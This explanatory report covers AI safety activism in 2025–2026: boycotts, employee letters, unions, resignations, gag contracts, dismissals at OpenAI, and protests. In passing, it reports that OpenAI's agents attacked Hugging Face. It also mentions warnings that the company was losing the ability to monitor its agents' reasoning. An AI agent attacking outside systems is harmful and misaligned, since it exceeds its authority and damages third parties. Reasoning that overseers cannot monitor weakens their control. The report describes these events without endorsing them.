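Campaigners do not have to settle what Amodei's motives are, because they can hold a company to its statements even if it asked for a slowdown because it is ahead. The bigger difficulty is that the American and Chinese governments would both have to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Even if every American company pledged to slow down, the demand would remain unmet unless Chinese companies joined without their government's support, which seems unlikely.

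### Boycotts

Campaigners can also try to reduce a company's income. QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026, urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. At $20 a month, a million subscribers who left for good would cost OpenAI $240 million a year. That would be a remarkable result for a volunteer campaign, but OpenAI raises tens of billions of dollars from investors and could survive the loss.

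The number of people who pledge to leave is poor evidence of how many paying subscribers OpenAI loses to the boycott, because some never paid, some will come back, and some would have cancelled anyway. A researcher could estimate the effect by comparing cancellations during the campaign with the usual rate, then checking how many of those people were still gone a few months later. OpenAI holds the necessary records but has little reason to release them if they show that the boycott is working. Its total revenue is not a good substitute, because revenue from new business customers could easily offset the loss of many individual subscribers.

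A boycott also needs a demand that the company can meet. The letter to Hassabis asked for three specific changes, and Google could have ended the dispute by making them. Customers who leave ChatGPT for several reasons give OpenAI no clear way to win them back. If they move to a rival that is training equally powerful models, the race continues with a different company leading it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

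Groups that criticise a company may also face legal demands from it. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. They included The Midas Project and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI laws. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some about a Californian AI safety bill. He saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics.

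OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas. He said Encode had entered the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they were working with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

A company in a lawsuit is entitled to ask whether its opponent is secretly paying the company's critics. That explains OpenAI's questions about Musk's money much better than its demands for messages about a state bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands burdened the recipients far more than the company. A nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and search its files, and it may have to warn donors and sources that their names could be disclosed. A group that plans to publish evidence against a company would be wise to keep its records in order, find a lawyer in advance, and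 decide beforehand which conversations need to stay confidential.

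## Organising employees across AI companies

Employees of an AI company already have information that outside critics have to ask for. An engineer may know about a skipped safety test months before any campaigner suspects it. Employees can also refuse to do the work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, top AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate with a dozen who threatened to leave, even if the law did not require it to.

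Some employees have much more power than others to slow a company's progress by stopping work. Those who design its chips or train its models can do so, but if its safety researchers stop, that may mainly reduce safety. This power may not last. Some staff at Google DeepMind's London office want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable, as Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

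### Why nobody wants to speak first

The first person to criticise an employer risks their job and may look like a crank, while everyone who agrees shares the benefit. Connor Leahy of ControlAI says that people kept quiet for a long time because they feared seeming too alarmist. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". At least some of his colleagues had apparently agreed with him for a while, but only in private.

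The American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this problem in 1978. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose ten employees at each of two companies are considering whether to sign an open letter.

| | How many names each person wants to see before signing | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
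| Company B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One |

At company A, the person with a threshold of 0 signs, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed. Company B is the same except that one person wants to see two names instead of one. The first employee signs, but everyone else needs at least two names, so nobody else signs. The average threshold is 4.5 at company A and 4.6 at company B, but a journalist who saw ten signatures at one company and one at the other would probably conclude that their staff held very different views.

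An organiser at company B could solve this problem by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only if all ten people sign. Each person would then appear beside nine colleagues, which is enough for even the most cautious to agree to sign. This is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds each signer only once a stated number of people have signed. The staff would have to trust the organiser not to leak an incomplete list.

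The model leaves out who the other signers are. A research director's name may reassure a nervous employee more than those of ten juniors.

### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. Some signed anonymously because they worried about repercussions, according to *Ex-OpenAI staff call for “right to warn” about AI risks without retaliation*.

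The signers wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If that process failed, they wanted no retaliation against people who went public.

OpenAI had made the clearest change shortly before the letter appeared. Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that they had signed it, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction. More than 500 people may have signed such an agreement, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists exposed it, so the letter did not cause the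 change.

The letter may have had more influence on lawmakers. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. A year later, Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, was still asking for whistleblower protections in a statement for a US Senate hearing, as the blogger thezvi reported.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

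The employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signers asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, a much smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

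More than 1,100 people from nearly a dozen companies had signed the statement by its launch, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Employees had circulated it beforehand, so most could sign without going first. By early October the total had reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. If she was right, at least nine in ten had not signed, though under the threshold model they may not all have opposed it.

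The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic publicly welcomed the statement. OpenAI did not respond when Metz and Ghaffary asked for comment, but Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signers. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

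An employee who signs next to the chief executive is hardly defying the company. The signatories also asked for government action, so a company could endorse the request without changing its own plans. Endorsing such warnings may even be good for business. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies saw Coxon's warning as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders before going public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of extinction also diverts attention from harm AI already causes, for example in war.

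Still, the statement may have made it easier for staff to press their employers later. Managers could not easily dismiss talk of a slowdown as eccentric when their own chief scientist had signed it. After Coxon resigned, employees at several companies urged top executives to pause development, but the attack and the resignation had given them strong reasons to do so regardless of the statement. "Pacing the Frontier" looks more like a statement employers agreed with than one that put pressure on them.

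### Support for whistleblowers

An employee who wants to disclose something specific needs legal advice before speaking to anyone else. The nonprofit Psst offers this advice confidentially to tech workers. According to Astral Codex Ten, when a document leaks, companies check how often each employee opened it, because someone agonising over whether to leak it probably read it repeatedly.

Another common mistake is to complain internally and then blow the whistle when managers do nothing, since the company can easily guess who did it. This is a problem for "A Right to Warn", whose signers asked for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. These people may have the best moral case for speaking out, but they will find it hardest to stay anonymous.

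### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to unite workers from different companies so that they can "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

By mid-November the coalition was supporting interested employees and investigating other ways to organise. It does not seem to have negotiated with a company yet. It could demand a deadline for Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators in their offices, as both companies have promised. Employees are well placed to check on this because they can see whether the evaluators have arrived and which meetings they attend.

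### Unions

Cassie Pritchard began trying to organise a safety-focused union in September, according to Astral Codex Ten. Two months later, organisers were still inviting employees to get in touch. The organisers may never seek official recognition, which in the United States usually requires a majority in a secret ballot.

American law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions ("concerted activity"), even if they have no recognised union. A company may not dismiss them for planning demands or striking over those conditions, although it can hire permanent replacements for strikers. Supervisors do not have this protection, which may exclude the many experienced AI researchers who manage teams.

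The law also limits what the workers can demand. Human extinction probably does not count as a working condition, because it would be no worse for employees than for everyone else. The staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs could count. Astral Codex Ten suggests starting with automation, which might attract colleagues who do not worry about extinction.

A more ambitious idea is for employees at rival companies to make agreements that would be legally risky for their executives to make under competition law. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and argue that Anthropic will do it first otherwise. Employees at both companies could agree to strike if their own employer built such a model. This agreement might be illegal, especially if the executives had quietly arranged it, and a company outside it could still build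 the model. It would also require many people who were prepared to lose their jobs, whereas supporting the letters has mostly required only a signature.

The most advanced union effort is at DeepMind in London, where, as of 1 December 2026, about 1,200 employees were due to vote on a union. Steinhorn reports that the union will win recognition if more people vote for it than against. Its supporters hope for a turnout above 50%. If 600 people voted, 301 votes could win, but those 301 people would be only a quarter of the staff and might struggle to organise an effective strike.

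Many of the DeepMind organisers are motivated by concern about military uses of AI, particularly by Israel in Gaza. They want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Management says the union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. If so, employees could win the vote without gaining any say over what they build.

Tech workers have little experience of unions. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other occupations. Steinhorn attributes this partly to high pay and stock options.

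### Resignations

Coxon said the Hugging Face attack had increased his fear that AI models were advancing far faster than companies could control them. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped". He wanted a pause in development.

Others soon spoke out while still in their jobs. On the day Coxon announced his resignation, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. The threshold model predicts this sequence once somebody goes first, but the July attack, which they had all seen, may also have prompted them to speak. The publicity also reached people outside the industry, and PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups jumped that week.

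Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in the following weeks. His team at DeepMind was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. By resigning, he stopped contributing to work he objected to, whereas a safety researcher who resigns gives up work they probably want the company to continue.

People who leave can usually speak more freely, but they no longer learn what the company is doing. When Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with AI company employees about extinction risk, most of the speakers had already left their companies. thezvi attributes this mainly to a culture that discourages current staff from talking. An employee the company badly wants to keep might achieve more by threatening to leave unless it makes a particular change, but has to be ready to leave if it refuses.

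### Contracts and equity

Contracts can restrict former employees as well. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, who had resigned from DeepMind over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Kirsch, who had left earlier that month for similar reasons, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said the clause made no exception for legally protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

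British law overrides any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. An employee with evidence that a model is dangerous might have legal protection, but one who only thinks the company is moving too fast might not. Even an unenforceable clause can discourage people who cannot afford to test it in court. One DeepMind employee thought the purpose of an unenforceable clause would be "to basically intimidate people".

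Equity gives employees another reason to hesitate. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public within the next year, and staff who own shares could lose money if a slowdown reduces the price. After the listings, some employees may eventually find it easier to speak out or resign because they have sold their shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns and gave no details of the breach.

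Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR. The company gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He believes it instead dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

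The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI agreed with all of this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The researchers also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, which would be more useful to employees than a general assurance.

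OpenAI may have had a good reason for the dismissals that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot examine its investigation to check. Its remaining employees have to guess what is safe to say. If the dismissals made everyone at company A want to see one more name before signing, the thresholds would run from 1 to 10 and nobody would sign.

The effect on other companies seems to have been weaker. Later in October, dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of the lifetime ban on criticism, and some posted an emoji reading "1984".

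### Signatures gathered and practices changed

| Action | Number of people | What they wanted | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 | Freedom to raise concerns without retaliation | OpenAI had already withdrawn its threat to equity, while DeepMind kept a lifetime ban on criticism in some contracts |
| Google petition, April 2026 | About 600 | No classified military work | Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon |
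| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,386 by early October | US support for tools to slow AI development | Several leaders signed and Anthropic endorsed it, but it did not ask companies to change anything |
| Objections to DeepMind's contracts, autumn 2026 | Dozens | An end to the lifetime ban on criticism | Google removed the ban on criticism after employment for new hires and promised not to enforce it against leavers |

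The smallest of the three campaigns in 2026 produced the clearest change. Kirsch had challenged the clause in a formal disclosure in September, without result. On 30 October, nine days after he and Liguori made it public, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Employees still wanted the ban removed from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, and by December Google was considering amending them. The same complaint had just failed in private, which is good evidence that publicity made the difference.

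Google could also drop an embarrassing clause without losing a customer, whereas the 600 petitioners were asking it to turn down a government contract. Turner, who resigned in June, said senior managers had insisted Google would not sign that deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. The petition did not stop the deal, and nothing in the reports suggests that the petitioners had threatened to stop work if Google went ahead.

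## Organising protests, marches and walkouts

Unlike employees, who can refuse to do work that a company needs, protesters seldom have anything to withhold, so they rely on numbers and publicity. Organisers have to choose a demand, a target, partners and a tactic, and decide what conduct they will accept from participants.

### Demands and targets

In March and July 2026, Stop the AI Race marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco to ask for a conditional pause, which the chief executives could have promised on their own. In September it turned to the city government. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, pointed out that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for government intervention and that the federal government had not responded. He wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a slowdown of frontier development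 in San Francisco. Local campaigners can reach a mayor more easily than a president, but a city could at most stop work within its limits, and the companies also have offices and data centres elsewhere.

The September march passed Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city, with Altman and Amodei among the speakers. The marchers urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) put the turnout at "dozens", while Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen. The group had drawn hundreds on a Saturday in July, but this march began at 9am on a Thursday, when many supporters probably had work or classes.

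PauseAI UK has also moved from companies towards government. Its director, Joseph Miller, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that two people took part in its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In February 2026 it was still asking chief executives to support a pause. In September it protested at the gates of Downing Street, and in November it marched there. A prime minister can propose a law that binds every company in the country, but protesters can more easily embarrass a company over a promise it has broken.

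### Counting the marchers

Counts of the same march can differ widely, partly because some people estimate the crowd at its peak and others count everyone who came that day. Transformer estimated that the London march in February had about 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including the assembly afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", which no other count supports.

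Turnout figures for the San Francisco marches also vary. Trazzi put the March turnout at nearly 200, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gave a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. For July, the San Francisco Chronicle reported more than 200 people, according to Hindustan Times. *San Francisco*, from the left-wing German site rf-news, put the number at around 350, and Financial Express put it at about 400. Hunter (2026), a local reporter, wrote only of "hundreds" in *Photos*. Depending on the count, the July march was anywhere from barely larger than the March one to twice its size.

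| Date and place (2026) | Organisers | Main demand | Attendance and who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | Transformer: about 300 at the peak; Pull the Plug: 500 over the day |
| March, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Companies should promise a conditional pause | Trazzi: nearly 200; Transformer: a few dozen to a couple of hundred |
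| 11 July, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | The same | San Francisco Chronicle: over 200; rf-news: around 350; Financial Express: about 400 |
| 17 September, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | The city should declare an AI emergency | Torrez: about two dozen; Africanews: dozens |
| 20 October, about 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development until the public has a say | KQED: about two dozen in San Francisco, with no national total |
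| 21 November, London | PauseAI UK | A pause in frontier development | Anews and Yeni Şafak: hundreds |

### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the London march in November should have drawn about 710 people, up from 300 at the February march almost nine months earlier. The best available count for November is "hundreds", which is too imprecise to show whether attendance grew.

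The starting figure is also in doubt. PauseAI UK shared the February march with Pull the Plug and estimated that each group supplied half the crowd, while in November it marched under its own name. It may therefore be fairer to start from 150 rather than 300, though Miller thinks 150 is a little low because many people came for both groups. The doubling time depends on this choice. A PauseAI protest in London at the end of June 2025 drew about 75 people, which implies two doublings in the following eight months if the February figure is 300, but only one if it is 150.

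| February figure | Doubling time | Prediction for 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 months | About 710 |
| 150 | 7 months | About 360 |
| 300 | 4 months, based on June 2025 | About 1,400 |
| 150 | 8 months, based on June 2025 | About 320 |

The November reports probably rule out 1,400, since journalists would have written "more than a thousand", but they fit the other three predictions. If exactly 300 people came, PauseAI UK could say that its own turnout had doubled, and a critic could say that attendance had not grown.

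Miller had predicted that the November march would be the world's largest AI safety demonstration "by a substantial margin". It would have needed well over 400 people to beat the highest count for San Francisco in July. Without a better count, nobody can tell whether it did.

A handful of protests cannot establish a trend because too much else changes between them. Miller says that turnout always depends on how much work goes into organising, and that one protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy. The day of the week, the partners and that month's news also matter. Attendance in San Francisco fell from hundreds in July to about two dozen in September, but two marches are not enough to show that the movement was shrinking. A useful series would need many protests by the same group in the same city, with the peak crowd counted the same way each time.

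Miller has accepted most of these criticisms and says nobody should treat seven months as a precise figure. His broader claim, that PauseAI UK's protests have grown since 2023, is much less open to doubt. Even if attendance doubled every seven months, the protests would stay fairly small for years, growing from 300 people in February 2026 to about 9,600 in January 2029. In PauseAI UK's most hopeful scenario, a million people march in Westminster, but only after an AI disaster has alarmed the public.

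### Volunteer sign-ups

PauseAI's weekly sign-ups changed much more sharply than the marches did, rising from about 100 after the Hugging Face attack to 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week. Miller told the Guardian, in the report that Formosa Deportiva republished, that handing out leaflets outside Brixton station had never been easier.

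Foot reported that "tens of thousands" had joined the campaign within days. That figure must measure something looser than volunteering, such as joining a mailing list, so it is not comparable to the 681.

Signing up to volunteer takes a minute, and many people do nothing afterwards. In the spring of 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who each gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event. Registering for a particular protest is a stronger commitment. For one protest in June 2025, more than 100 people registered and about 75 came.

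The 681 volunteers were also spread over a confederation with groups in 17 countries, so an average national group would have gained about 40. San Francisco's September march attracted only dozens of people, even though it took place about a week after Coxon resigned. PauseAI could show how much of the surge lasted by publishing how many of that week's volunteers were still active three months later.

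### The pledge to march on Washington

Some campaigners have tried to avoid small marches. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and readers can pledge on the book's website to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. According to the site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page, the organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and they aim to give at least a month's notice.

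The pledge is an assurance contract, like those that could help cautious employees sign an open letter. Suppose a supporter in Chicago would gladly pay $500 to join a crowd of 100,000, but would feel foolish in a crowd of 200. If everyone thinks this way, nobody books a ticket, even if 100,000 people would have enjoyed being there together. The pledge removes the risk of paying to join a small crowd. It also keeps the organisers from holding a small march, which they believe can send the wrong message.

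The contract solves this problem only if enough people want to march, hear about the pledge and believe it might succeed. It had 711 pledges when the page's designer appealed for more in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, hoping that passing 1,000 would make the idea look plausible enough to snowball. By 31 May 2026 the count was 1,056, and another 1,896 people wanted only to hear news. At that pace, reaching 100,000 would take more than 70 years. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation came later and may have raised the total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was still promoting the pledge in August.

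A public counter can discourage people from signing a pledge. Someone who sees that it has reached only 1% of its target has little reason to sign soon, and a thousand others may also be waiting for the total to rise. An organiser could hide the total, but then nobody would know whether to keep a weekend free for the protest.

One commenter objected that even with 30 days' notice, they could attend on fewer than half of all possible dates. Others supported the treaty but did not accept the website's claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Another objection was that San Francisco or London would be easier for people who already work on AI safety. The designer replied that the march was aimed at policymakers in Washington, and that no city had more than a few thousand likely marchers anyway.

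They disagreed most about the threshold. One commenter wanted to start with 10,000 people, pointing to Moscow in 2011, where a first large rally against election fraud encouraged more people to attend the second. The designer answered that the first of those rallies had at least 50,000 people, and that a march of 10,000 would take nearly as much work as one of 100,000 and require asking famous supporters for favours twice. But with about 1,000 pledges, 100,000 seems unattainable, which weakens that argument. A threshold of 5,000 would test whether people who pledge actually travel, and one good march might bring in some of those who have so far asked only for news.

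### Narrow protests and broad coalitions

A protest with a narrow focus keeps its message clear but may appeal to few people. Transformer described the San Francisco protesters in March as mostly men and nearly all white, carrying signs that were hard for outsiders to understand. It argued that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could attract more people, and that some of them would then take extinction seriously. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, said that people who worry about present problems may still believe in "Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

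Data centres can also draw people into campaigning, because people can see them and object to planning applications. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21, a rural conservation charity's list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000. Not all of these supporters have marched, but the increase alone is 12 times the size of February's London march.

According to PauseAI, that march was the first coalition march of AI activist groups. Its supporters included Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres around the country on the same weekend. Miller found that most people in AI safety like such coalitions in theory but have misgivings when a partner does not emphasise extinction. He gave PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and demands so it could recruit at a joint event without adopting Pull the Plug's message.

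Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026, and its October walkout reached about 50 cities and campuses. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* lists the walkout's national demands: a pause on new AI development until the public has more say, a share in the economic benefits, and stronger safety protections.

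Local organisers added their own concerns. The Florida students focused on surveillance. In Colorado, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, one organiser talked about cheating and the climate, and another wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. The president of the Massachusetts teachers' union wanted "schools, not screens", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

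This freedom probably helped Irreplaceable reach so many places in two months, but it made the demand harder to follow. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* describes the students' demand both as a freeze on data centre construction and as a freeze on AI development. A lawmaker could grant the first without the second, because companies can keep training models in existing data centres.

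PauseAI UK prefers to stay focused on future AI. It thinks that campaigning on present harms would distract it from the worst risks, and that a group with "pause" in its name will grow automatically as AI alarms more people. The September surge supports the second point, since Coxon's warning about extinction brought in volunteers without help from a coalition partner.

The two London groups have since organised separately. Pull the Plug planned its own march for 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's, starting from almost the same place, outside the BBC. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Its main complaints are misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage, and it does not mention extinction. Separate marches let each group focus on its own concerns, but anyone who shares both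 sets of concerns has to march on two Saturdays, and journalists may not cover the second march.

### Disruption and lawful protest

Pull the Plug's founders are Frieda Lurken, who also helped start the climate campaign Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group describes itself as non-violent in *Let People Control AI*, but it interrupts other people's events. In September 2026, one of its members gave an unscheduled speech at a London AI conference, accusing the industry of incompetence at best. Staff removed her, according to the Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*. In October, members went to a hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, unfurled a banner and filmed themselves being thrown out.

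An argument for this tactic is that it needs only a few people. Three went to the hotel, and the conference speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the Washington Post. Executives also had to hear the criticism in person. One of the three, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, told the Guardian she wanted to show others that they did not have to feel powerless. However, liking a post takes little effort, and Pull the Plug was still small in October.

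Maxime Fournes of PauseAI calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He predicts that it would set off an "immune response" in the wider public and let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. Climate protesters' road blockades support his view, since they alienated the public, according to the Guardian report. One of the Pull the Plug members at the October action had glued herself to roads. His objection applies less to a speech at an industry conference, which inconveniences investors and executives more than commuters. But companies may not distinguish between a speech and a blockade, and PauseAI's rule against breaking the law means its volunteers don't have to judge each case.

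Lawful protest also makes it easier to work with the police. Earlier protests outside OpenAI's headquarters led to arrests and charges, but in July 2026 the police closed streets for the marchers and there were no confrontations, as rf-news reported.

Many of those earlier arrests involved Stop AI, whose members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance, and the Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester to be jailed for direct action. Prosecution is very hard on defendants, but it can also bring publicity. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage, as part of the Stop AI members' trial.

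Hunger strikers put pressure on a company without breaking the law or obstructing anyone. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices, and Trazzi then began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic*, Reichstadter took only water, electrolytes and multivitamins. He wanted Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and to answer his hand-delivered letter. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would release no new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause too.

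Trazzi's request was easier to grant, because DeepMind would not have had to give anything up until its rivals agreed. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he replied "I think so". Stop the AI Race cites this reply on its website, but he gave it about four months after the strike, and there is no evidence that the strike prompted it. A hunger strike becomes more dangerous every day, so a company willing to look callous can usually wait for the striker to quit.

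### Stop AI's breakdown and the attack on Altman's home

In late 2025 Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, after one of its leaders said Kirchner had punched him during a disagreement about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared a few days later. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, which led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

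Stop AI acted responsibly in passing on the warning, which it could do because its members knew him. But expelling him ended whatever influence they had over him. Groups that expect members to face arrest need a plan for a member who becomes angry or isolated, including a person outside the quarrel who can stay in touch. By July 2026 other groups were willing to work with Stop AI again, and rf-news lists it alongside PauseAI in the coalition behind that month's march.

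Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police arrested two more people on suspicion of shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the first man.

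The documented link to a campaign group is 34 messages that the first suspect reportedly posted over about two years on PauseAI's Discord server, which anyone can join. The messages do not show that he was a member or that anyone at PauseAI knew of a plan. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer found that people working on AI also quickly condemned it, while many social media users outside the field joked or cheered.

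Transformer also suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. One case cannot settle this, but the suspect had apparently already found a lawful group looking for volunteers, which counts somewhat against the theory. PauseAI's moderators could still learn from the attack by deciding in advance which posts to report to the police and who will contact a person who seems to be in despair.

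The Guardian report describes two other attacks in 2026: shots fired into an Indianapolis politician's home over data centre plans, and vandalism at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It does not connect either attack with PauseAI, Stop AI or Pull the Plug. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Leiden, expects more such attacks if governments ignore demands for accountability.

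Rules against violence leave open how harshly protesters may speak. Trazzi led the July marchers in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. PauseAI Global would presumably object, because it considers attacks on people's character a breach of nonviolence. But each group in a coalition can enforce its standards only on its own members.

### The charge that the protests are manufactured

After the September march, the American conservative site Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). Eastman called the alarm about AI "manufactured" and put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

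Donors with strong views, such as the Future of Life Institute and some technology insiders, fund part of this activity. It is less clear who funds Stop the AI Race and Irreplaceable. Donations can pay for organisers and coaches, but nothing in the coverage suggests anybody paid people to march. Some volunteers have made sacrifices. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, who has put her astrophysics degree on hold to campaign with PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

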